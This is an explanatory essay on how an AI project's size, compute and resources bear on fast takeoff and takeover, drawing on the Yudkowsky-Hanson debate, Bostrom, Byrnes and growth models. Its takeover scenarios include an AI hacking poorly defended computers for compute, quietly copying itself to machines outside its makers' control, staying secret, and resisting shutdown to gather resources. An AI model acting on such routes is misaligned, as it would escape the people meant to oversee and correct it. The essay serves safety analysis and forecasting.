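# Does the size and starting resource base of an initial AI project affect the case for rapid takeover?

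## What is being asked: project size, takeoff speed and takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes, suddenly or gradually. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off runaway progress, and later writers added that such a machine might take control of the world before anyone could respond. In the best-known version of the argument, a small team with little hardware builds the machine. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom 1*, still believes something close to that version, but reports that most of his colleagues consider it somewhere between extremely unlikely and already refuted. If they are right about the small team, it is unclear how much of the rest of the argument also fails.

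In one imagined case, nine people with a room full of computers build an AI about as capable as a good human researcher. The AI works on improving its own design, and a week later it surpasses every human at every intellectual task. In another, a company with tens of billions of dollars takes five years to bring its AI through the same range of ability. The company sells each version along the way, rivals follow a few months behind, and government ministers learn about the product from the news.

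Suppose that both AIs end up with aims their makers did not intend. Over five years, the company, its rivals and its government have many more chances to notice. But the nine people's AI must find money, machines and human helpers before it can do much outside the room, while the company's AI already has data centres to run on and customers who let it into their systems. So it is not obvious which case is worse. Because the cases differ in several ways at once, simply comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

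*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. When it begins depends on what "human level" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), uses "artificial general intelligence" for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a workable definition of the starting point. A project's *resource base* is what it has when takeoff begins: staff, money, data, access to the outside world, and compute. *Compute* means computing hardware and the calculations it performs, which developers use to train AI, run it and test ideas.

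### Size, speed, discontinuity and concentration

The size of a project is a separate question from how quickly takeoff happens in calendar time, whether it involves a sudden jump, and how far one project does all the work. Much of the literature combines the last three in a single term. The LessWrong wiki's entry *AI takeoff* defines a "hard takeoff" as an increase in capability that is fast, abrupt and local. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the argument, used "FOOM" in much the same way. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him predicting a local increase over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", ending in an AI far smarter than anything else around. With a definition like that, a reader who finds good reason to doubt that takeoff would be abrupt can easily assume that it would not be fast either.

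*Takeoff speed* is how long takeoff lasts in calendar time, measured from human-level intelligence to "strong superintelligence", an intelligence vastly greater than that of present-day humanity combined. The standard classes come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, gives them as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). By this measure, the nine people's week is fast and the company's five years are moderate, though many people would now call five years slow.

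Bostrom cared about the classes because they limit how anyone could respond. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019) reports his view that a takeoff lasting decades should give humanity time to coordinate and to work out how to give AI the right aims. If it lasts hours, nobody need notice anything unusual before, in Bostrom's words, the "game is already lost". A moderate takeoff might last two years, which is enough time for a government to pass emergency measures but rarely enough to negotiate a treaty and build an inspectorate.

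These classes are not defined by size, so a large project can be fast and a small one slow. A company with a million AI chips that has just automated its research staff might have a far stronger system within a week, if the AI researchers need only better software that they can write and test on chips the company already owns. A team of nine might instead reach human level on one room of machines, need eighteen months to train each improved system and be unable to afford more hardware. Eighteen months is the team's *generation time*, the time that one turn of the self-improvement loop takes. If the team needs ten turns to get far beyond human ability, the process will take fifteen years.

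A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability far above the previous trend. Progress can also be fast without one. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares fast, continuous progress to Mount Everest, where height changes very little from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still too steep to want to ski down. Alexander was discussing a forecast that the researcher Tom Davidson made with a model of gradual, continuous progress. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within a year after that.

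The habit of calling smooth progress "slow" has made this harder to see. Paul Christiano, who did much to popularise the usage, meant a world in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. The LessWrong post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* suggests that smooth takeoffs will on average be faster than sharp ones. In a smooth takeoff, AI at every stage is already helping to build the next, whereas a sharp takeoff suggests that developers made little use of AI in AI research until near the end.

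Progress can also be smooth at first and then sudden. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes AI that improves gradually until its general intelligence is a little below human level, crosses a threshold, and then improves rapidly. The company could release products steadily for five years and then have a week like the one in the nine people's room.

*Concentration* is the share of strategically relevant AI progress that happens inside one project. A company with $40 billion and four equal rivals has a fifth of the field's money, while nine people with a discovery nobody else has made may account for nearly all the progress that matters on a tiny budget. Absolute resources and relative share therefore affect different parts of the argument. The number of experiments a project can run depends on its own compute, but whether others can catch up with it or stop its AI depends on what those others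 have.

Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other means sufficient for complete world domination. Such a lead is relative by definition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, a budget that would have been far larger than any AI project's in 2011 might now be mid-sized.

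### The argument in six premises

The usual starting point is a short passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) includes this condition when it quotes the passage. Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The passage does not mention a small team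 or a budget, and its only timetable is a guess that the machine would arrive before 2000.

Getting from there to a takeover by one project's AI requires six premises.

1. An AI becomes able to improve AI.
2. Its improvement outruns the human response.
3. The improvement happens mostly inside one project.
4. The resulting lead is enough for takeover.
5. The AI's aims conflict with human interests.
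6. Nobody finds and fixes the fault in time.

Premises 1 to 4 are about what an AI could do, premise 5 is about what it would try to do, and premise 6 is about whether people would stop it. Refuting any one of them would rule out this route to takeover, but it would not show that AI is safe. For example, if premise 3 is false, AIs from several projects might still together take control away from people.

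Premise 1 describes *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This loop can exist and still be too weak to matter. Grace illustrates this with Google. If the company made searching the internet 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, it would save 0.05 per cent of its work time, and its next improvements would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom uses *crossover* for the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They suggest that planners revise their longer timelines if AI comes to automate more than half of that research. Size could matter here in two ways.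 A large project depends on many outside inputs, from chip factories to contractors, so its AI may have to take over much of that outside work before the project mainly improves itself. Once it has AI researchers, though, a large project can run far more of them than a small one can.

For premise 2, an *intelligence explosion* means recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Whether one occurs depends on generation time and on the *returns to research effort* (*r*), which measure whether growing AI research labour outpaces diminishing returns as easy discoveries run out. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates once research is fully automated. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the same issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and posed it as a set of open questions.

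Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force decisions much faster than human institutions are suited to make them, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. One commenter on *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* would measure the time people have to respond as the interval between when senior government people realize what is coming and when AIs arrive that are together capable of taking over the world. That interval depends on who is in office as well as on the technology.

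It is hard to predict how the size of the project affects premise 2. A small project may reach human level with a lot of cheap hardware still to buy, and could therefore expand suddenly, whereas a large one has presumably bought it already. A participant in Grace's reading group made a similar point about money, that an AI able to earn or steal funds makes a huge difference to "9 men in a basement" but rather little to a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. However, a large project can test many more ideas at once.

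Project size seems most closely connected to premises 3 and 4, though again the effect could run in either direction. A small team might be alone because it has an insight that nobody else shares, as in the "brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky described in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. A very large project might be alone because nobody else can pay for the machines. The lead an AI needs for takeover depends on where it starts. In a basement, its technical superiority has to make up for having no money, allies or factories. Inside a large company, it may need a smaller lead over its rivals, but it also faces more security staff.

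Premise 5 is that Good's condition fails, and the reasons for believing it have little to do with growth rates. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. People who hold the premise often compare this with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, but most people who understand this do not organise their lives around it. An AI might likewise know what its makers wanted without sharing that aim. Almost any aim also gives an AI some reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off. In Byrnes's scenario, an AI built without some future technical breakthrough would have no intrinsic interest in whether humans live or die. Other researchers expect much better results from training and testing. The dispute is unresolved, but the question about project size does not depend on it.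 We can grant premise 5 for the sake of argument and ask what follows for the nine people and for the company.

Premise 6 depends on timing. The *critical try* is the first deployment of an AI that could take control if its aims were wrong, a failure nobody could undo. The *point of no return* is the moment after which humans can no longer prevent a takeover. It may pass long before anyone sees a takeover, for example if an AI has quietly copied itself to machines its makers do not control. The company's five years of releases would give it many weaker systems to learn from before its critical try. Researchers disagree about whether lessons from systems too weak to take over apply to the first one that could, and hence about whether the argument needs a fast takeoff. A rich company can pay for more testing than nine people can, and outsiders will watch it more closely. But paying customers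 and close competitors also give it reasons to release the next version before testing is finished.

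## Why a small team was expected to build it first

If researchers need only a few more ideas to build advanced AI, a gifted team of nine with ordinary computers might find them as easily as a rich company would. The team has almost no chance if researchers still need a great deal of knowledge and many tools and machines. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges.

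### A few insights and plenty of hardware

Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to come from a team much like the small groups then trying to build one. The team would find some deep insights, combine them with published work, and produce a program able to rewrite itself. He thought people overestimated how hard this would be because they did not understand the problem. Physicists know that building a star is hard because it requires gathering a vast amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind felt enormous because nobody knew how to do it, but it might prove manageable once somebody understood it.

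Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data. He took at least 90 per cent of that to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, brain included. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new machinery. Their brains have nearly all the same parts, yet only humans do science. In 2011 he estimated that AI needed "about ten more insights" as big as Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about cause and effect. He was sure the number was not a thousand and doubted it was a hundred, though he admitted this was one of his more intuitive judgements.

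Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* used historical cases to set a lower limit on the returns to better design. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the subject in a written discussion. Yudkowsky argued there that natural selection adds genes a few at a time and shaped early humans for tasks such as chipping flint, yet the same brains later managed metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concluded that some small design change must give ability in many fields at once, and that AI researchers might stumble on it too.

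A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain does so much in parallel mainly to make up for its slow neurons. If so, a mid-sized computer cluster with the right program might think faster than a person even if it had less total computing power than a brain. Writers on AI call this a *hardware overhang*, meaning that existing machines are already more powerful than the job requires and only the software is missing.

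A small project could also acquire more hardware after it succeeded. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then learns to break into badly defended computers across the internet and gains ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times faster, its plans would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would run on the larger number of machines.

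Yudkowsky made two more assumptions that favored the winning team. He thought the last insight could matter far more than its share of the total, so rivals with most of the insights could still have little to show for them. He also expected improvements to stay with the team that made them. AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that one could rarely use what another had learned, and most started their learning from scratch. A team could also protect its lead through secrecy. When an audience member asked in 2011 whether the basement team would release nothing until it was ready, Yudkowsky said he was not planning for the basement to have windows, suggesting that he expected the team to work in secret.

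None of this quite shows that nine people would be enough. Ten insights might fit on a page and still take ten thousand researchers to find, and Yudkowsky told Hanson that whether compact insights exist and how many people it takes to find them are separate questions. He thought a small group could find them because progress in AI would come from choosing very good people and leaving them alone, not from throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at the problem. If he was right, a company's money would give it little advantage.

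### Hanson's reply: thousands of small insights

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools for making better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead in computing, the most powerful technology of its century, and used its own inventions every day. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which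 usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

He applied the same idea to minds by separating *architecture*, a system's most important and least modular features, from *content*, its many small and replaceable parts. New York is powerful mainly because so many people do so many particular things there. A planner could design a much better city in the desert, but few people would move there. If minds resemble cities, AI developers will get ahead by accumulating content, much of which they will buy, share or copy. The AI industry might then grow very fast without any one project leaving the others behind.

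Hanson also considered a team that finds twenty deep insights in a row, each of which makes its system twice as effective. The total gain is 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought this was far too little, because going from an unimportant program to one able to take over the world required more than twenty orders of magnitude of improvement, which is over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky's estimate was much lower. He expected years of ordinary work to bring an AI to a critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it could develop advanced nanotechnology. Six orders of magnitude is about twenty doublings, so the same twenty insights would be just enough at the top of his range.

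Hanson and Yudkowsky also read the history of AI differently. Both admired Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules, and knew that it had soon stopped improving. Lenat concluded that Eurisko had too little knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a huge store of facts entered by hand. Hanson agreed with this diagnosis, but Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had been given the knowledge and had not taken off either. He thought chimpanzees were better evidence for his view, since they know some things that humans do not, such as how to fish for ants with a stick, but do not do well in any branch of science.

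The chimpanzee example is good evidence that content is of little use without a suitable architecture. It is weaker evidence that a suitable architecture makes content easy to acquire, since a human child has the architecture and still needs about twenty years of learning from other people to become a scientist. Yudkowsky predicted that a well-designed mind would need far less data than a person, so little that a few programmers could teach it at first, but nobody had built such a mind.

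### Bostrom: a small team on top of a large field

*Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book, reports that he thought the size of the successful project would depend on the route to superintelligence. A project that took a route other than AI would probably have to be large. He left the size of an AI project open, because if many insights had accumulated in published research and freely available software, a small team might only need to put them together.

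In that case Hanson's thousands of contributors exist, but most of them work outside the project that completes the AI. Engelbart's team had to invent nearly everything it used, whereas a team that starts after decades of open research can download nearly everything it needs. A participant in the reading group noted that open publication helps small teams more than large ones, because large teams could have done more of the work themselves.

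Bostrom also distinguished the people who work on a project from those who control it. Five of a company's ten thousand employees may control it, while a team of nine may work for a ministry. So a large project can still give power to very few people.

In a dissent he contributed to Grace's page, Christiano argued that a small group with a technical advantage will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the advantage is big enough to make up for its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely, and expected the group to sell or lease its technology first, since a technology is worth more when more people use it. His estimate implies that a project with fewer starting resources needs a larger jump in productivity,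 which makes takeover harder in that respect.

### Byrnes's revival

*Language models* changed most people's minds about whether a small team would be first. These models learn by predicting text, and developers improved them largely by adding data, computing power and staff. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* still defends the small-team view. He does not expect language models to reach superintelligence, but thinks somebody will find a different, much more efficient learning algorithm, and that the old argument will apply to it.

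Byrnes says he knows that a very powerful learning algorithm exists, because people have one in their heads. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same six-layered structure. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. A rather small genome specifies it, and its design has hardly changed since people lived on the savannah, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do. If any of them were right and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that did what the cortex does, but nobody has managed this. Byrnes infers that at least one very powerful algorithm has yet to be discovered.

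He guesses, from his views about which computations the brain performs, that one gaming graphics card could train an AI with human ability from scratch and run it at human speed. Training it would take about a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest language models of 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten high-end AI chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that, so knowing the location of every large data centre would help governments only a little.

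The estimate of research effort is just as low. Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it may be zero to thirty person-years of work away from superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress in language models in which millions of person-years go into the same stretch. Nine people would need a little over three years to do thirty person-years of work, while a company with a thousand researchers would need eleven days, if the work could be divided that finely. So even on Byrnes's numbers, the small team wins only if the large companies are working on something else or find out too late.

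Byrnes thinks they may well be working on something else, because language models are a poor guide to the kind of AI he expects. These models get most of their power from imitating human writing, which makes them useful quickly but, he argues, leaves them near the limit of what people already know. People learn differently. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created one, whereas he thinks a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing grammar. He compares the missing algorithm with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it well past that level. An AI of this sort might look like a curiosity for years and then pass through the human range within months.

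One objection to Byrnes's view is that if a much better algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes admits that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive years later than they could have, but he gives examples of some that did, including wheels on suitcases. He also points out that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Pearl and others produced a simple framework. Another objection is that language models will find the new algorithm themselves, which would make it one more step in a gradual process. Byrnes predicts that they will help only as programming libraries and search engines do.

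Byrnes also argues, unlike Yudkowsky, that AI need not improve itself before it becomes superintelligent, because human researchers can cover the short remaining distance. Self-improvement could follow, but he thinks the important part would be over by then. His argument therefore doesn't need premise 1, and the objection that recursive self-improvement will be slow doesn't apply to it. But it depends entirely on the claim that the remaining distance is short.

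### The demand for a weaker version first

That claim attracted the most serious criticism. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that someone will have a worse version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one. He expects developers to combine this version with language models and use it to earn money, so its effects will partly merge into existing trends. He also expects them to run it on far more hardware than it will eventually need. In his view, somebody with a very large cluster will train a system that automates much of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

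Another comment provides rough prices for this. The commenter argued that the cost of experiments has changed, in reply to a critic who saw nothing to suggest that a better algorithm would turn up within ten years if language models fail, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found one. A human brain may perform about 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, and by 2025 a training run of that size cost about $200,000. The commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At the 2025 price, a training run of the size Byrnes estimated would cost about $13,000.

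Nine people could pay for that, or for several failed attempts. But Greenblatt thinks that early versions might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain. At the same price per operation, one run would cost $200 million. Whether a small team in a basement or a company builds it first therefore depends largely on how efficient the first working version is. The cortex shows that an efficient algorithm is possible, but not that the first version will be efficient, because researchers do not usually find the efficient form of a technology first.

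The $200,000 figure also leaves out the cost of finding a design. The original critic pointed out that a brain learns with a lifetime's computation, but evolution used vastly more to find the brain's design. The commenter who gave the figure agreed that both comparisons deserve some weight, and thought that cheap computing could not by itself justify more than about a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years.

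Byrnes replied to Greenblatt that weaker versions will exist but will not impress anyone. To attract attention, a new kind of AI has to do something language models cannot, and he thinks any version able to do so will already be nearly complete. He also argued that anyone who expects gradual progress has to name an obstacle that lets an AI do impressive work but still keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he could not think of one.

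One commenter argued that because evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, the brain's algorithm may contain about twenty separate innovations. A team with twelve of them might have an AI that is very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and would still have eight hard problems to solve. Another commenter replied that people who copy a finished machine need not follow the order in which it developed. Steam engines improved step by step, but someone who rebuilds a modern one part by part may get no movement until the last part is in.

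Yudkowsky gave a similar answer in his discussion with Christiano. An earlier system with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability, let alone 95 per cent of its effect on the world. He reckoned that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology, yet they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in playing strength. These cases show that weaker precursors do not guarantee a gradual rise in ability, but not that the jump will happen on cheap hardware. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a well-funded laboratory inside Google.

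A different objection is that there may be no much better algorithm to find. One commenter noted that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, and that these match it without clearly beating it. That suggests the designs share a bottleneck, and that most gains come from scale whichever one a developer chooses. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck may be in the whole approach. This seems right, because the alternatives are all neural networks that learn from much the same text in much the same way, so their similar scores are little evidence about an algorithm that learns differently. The scores do make it less likely that a clever change to existing systems will let a small team overtake the companies.

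### What the projects of 2026 refute

None of the small groups Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008 leads the field. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built the strongest AI systems of 2026, and each put thousands of people and billions of dollars a year into the work. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took OpenAI about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly seventy times the estimate for a brain over a lifetime.

This refutes Yudkowsky's forecast of who would be ahead at this stage, and the view of research behind it. Applying large amounts of computing power to the problem worked very well. Hanson's emphasis on content also looks better than it did, since language models became useful by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. But Hanson expected many specialised AIs that would trade skills with one another, and the companies have instead built single systems that write, program and do mathematics. Yudkowsky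 was closer on that point, because he had argued that human-like performance in one field would bring performance in many others.

The record is much weaker evidence about AI that does not yet exist, and one commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated how weak. The gradual view predicted heavy investment in earlier AI, which happened, while the small-team view predicted almost nothing about it either way. The commenter counted this as about two-to-one evidence for the gradual view. By that estimate, someone who had given the small-team view a 50 per cent chance should lower it to 33 per cent, and someone who had given it 90 per cent should lower it to 82 per cent. The commenter gave about a 3 per cent chance that a team with fewer than 32 high-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI.

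The growth of the industry may have made such an event more dangerous if it happens. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* suggested that the hardware overhang had probably been used up. That is plausible for language models, because companies put new chips to work as soon as they can get them. But every new data centre adds to the overhang for an algorithm as efficient as the one Byrnes describes. He expects that by the time anyone discovers it, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

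Three researchers inside a large company could also find the missing algorithm and run it on the company's chips the same day. The insight would be as sudden as Yudkowsky imagined, but the project would already have the machines that his thousand-processor AI had to steal.

### Surprise, secrecy and an unprepared world

The assumption that a small team would build the AI first also explained why nobody would be in a position to stop it. A project with no products, customers or large investors gives outsiders no trend to follow. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI he describes could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. Because it would cost so little, its makers would not need to sell an early version to pay for the next one, and the rest of the world might never see a weaker model.

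A small project could also more plausibly stay secret. According to Grace, Bostrom thought governments could watch very large projects fairly easily but would struggle to trace a small one designed to stay hidden. Secrecy mattered even if takeoff was not especially fast. Yudkowsky told Hanson that his own core argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of", which is more plausible for nine people than for a company with thousands of staff.

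Finally, the AI would arrive in a world much like the present one, where nobody had yet had reason to secure computers, markets and institutions against anything so capable. Christiano has suggested that earlier, safer AIs could use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need, for instance by taking easy profits and protecting vulnerable machines. A small secret project leaves no time for that. Byrnes doubts that time would be enough, and argues that even after five years of mediocre AIs running across the world's chips, a far more capable one could outbid or overpower them all.

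## How starting resources affect the speed of self-improvement

Unlike Byrnes, most people who expect a fast takeoff think the AI will have to improve itself. How fast it can improve itself depends partly on how many copies the project can afford to run.

Bostrom's book describes the process with a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

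*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, whether from people or from the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort it takes to make the system smarter by a given amount. After crossover, the system supplies most of the effort, so effort rises as the system improves. If recalcitrance stays the same, each gain in intelligence makes the next one larger. If recalcitrance rises quickly enough, progress slows even though the system is getting smarter.

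Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely because he expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall when AI reached human level. In one of his examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, but MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes his warning that the example would break down near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". Katja Grace objected that without estimates of how much the effort would grow and how far away crossover was, nothing in the argument set AI apart from other technologies.

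### From a ratio to a growth model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy example in which an AI can do every task in AI software research, but its makers never get any more chips. The AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough good ideas to halve the computing power it needs. After two months, the same machines can run two AIs. If the next halving takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, four AIs need four and a half months. The number of AIs doubles with each halving, but the number of papers needed for the next one triples, so progress fizzles out.

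Now suppose each halving takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The intervals shrink from 2 months to 1.5 and then to about 1.1. If nothing interrupted the process, they would add up to 8 months, at which point the number of AIs would be infinite.

A project that began with a hundred AIs would progress a hundred times faster in either version. In the explosive version, it would reach an infinite workforce after about two and a half days. In the other, its first halving would take 15 hours, but each later halving would still take 50% longer than the one before. The extra AIs make progress faster but don't change whether it speeds up or slows down over time.

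Economists have a more general version of this. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new ideas, and the philosopher Toby Ord applies it to AI (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*):

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the quality of the software, measured by how much useful AI work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast *A* rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive the researchers are.

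The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them try the same things or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling in how good the software is reduces the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it by about a quarter.

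With human researchers, *L* depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research, *L* depends on the software as well, because better software gets more labour out of the same chips. A project with compute *C* has AI labour equal to *C* × *A*. Putting this in place of *L* gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* then gives the growth rate, which is the proportion by which the software improves each year:

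growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the growth rate rises as the software gets better, and slows down if λ is smaller than β. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ/β, so the threshold between acceleration and slowdown is *r* = 1.

Other writers define *r* slightly differently. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is above 1 in the same cases as λ/β but has different values. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. This equals λ/β as long as research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, as it roughly has in the past.

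Compute, *C*, appears only as a multiplier in the growth rate, so a project with more compute goes through the same stages sooner. The exponents λ and β determine the shape of the growth curve. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down, and a company cannot make it accelerate by buying a larger stock of chips. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates even for a project with few resources, but it may take a very long time to become impressive.

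The initial pace of improvement matters even if progress then slows. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. With a tenth of the labour, and assuming researchers never duplicate effort, the first doubling alone would take ten months.

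Ord points out that a model like this describes a "labour explosion", in which a project can run more and more researchers of the same ability. It leaves out the possibility that the researchers also get smarter, so he regards it as something of a lower bound.

### A project with a hundredth of the compute

We can use the model to estimate roughly how much a shortage of compute matters, though the numbers here are only illustrative. Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4, and suppose that a large project's software initially grows at a rate of 1 a year, which would double it in about eight months if the growth rate stayed constant. If the project's compute and starting software are both set to 1, the equation is dA/dt = A^1.2. After *t* years, the software is then 1/(1 − t/5)^5 times as good as at the start, and this ratio becomes infinite when *t* reaches 5.

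This result is useful even if infinite software progress is impossible. Ord takes the date at which the model predicts infinite progress to mean that some factor the model leaves out, such as a minimum generation time, must become dominant before then.

A small project starts with the same software as a large one but a hundredth of the compute and researchers. Its researchers duplicate less of one another's work, so its growth starts about 16 times slower (100^0.6) rather than 100 times. Every stage then takes about 16 times as long.

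| | Large project | Small project |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 1/100 |
| Growth rate at the start | 1 a year | 0.06 a year |
| Software twice as good | 8 months | 10 years |
| Software 100 times as good | 3 years | 48 years |
| Software a million times as good | 4.7 years | 74 years |
| Software becomes infinite | 5 years | 79 years |

When the large project's five years are over, the small project's software is only about 39 per cent better than when it started.

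To make up for its missing chips and match the labour that the large project had at the start, the small project needs software 100 times as good. But by then it has used up the easy ideas, so the same amount of labour achieves less, and it grows at only about a sixth of the large project's initial rate. To match that rate, it needs software a million times as good.

In general, a project with 1/*k* of the compute needs software *k*^(r/(r−1)) times as good to match a larger project's initial growth rate. When *r* is 1.5, a project with 1/100 of the compute needs software 100^3, or a million, times as good. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that once AI has fully automated AI research, software could become between a million (10^6) and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching effective limits. At the low end of that range, the small project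 would use up every possible improvement just to reach the large project's initial growth rate.

The example assumes that the projects are isolated from each other, which favours the large one. A small project that could read its rival's papers would not have to make every discovery itself. If it could copy all the rival's software immediately, the two would improve together, and the small project would lag only in how much labour it could run.

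Full automation is also a large assumption, though it is more plausible than it used to be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures on how much of the company's research and development work AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Until AI does nearly all the work, a project's growth depends heavily on people.

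Grace compares two imaginary projects, each a tenth the size of the rest of the world and growing equally fast at first. One supplies all its own inputs, and the other gets most of them from outside. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner and more abruptly because its inputs grow as fast as it does. So a small project whose AI can do everything might overtake a larger one that still depends on human researchers, even though it would lose to the larger one if both were fully automated.

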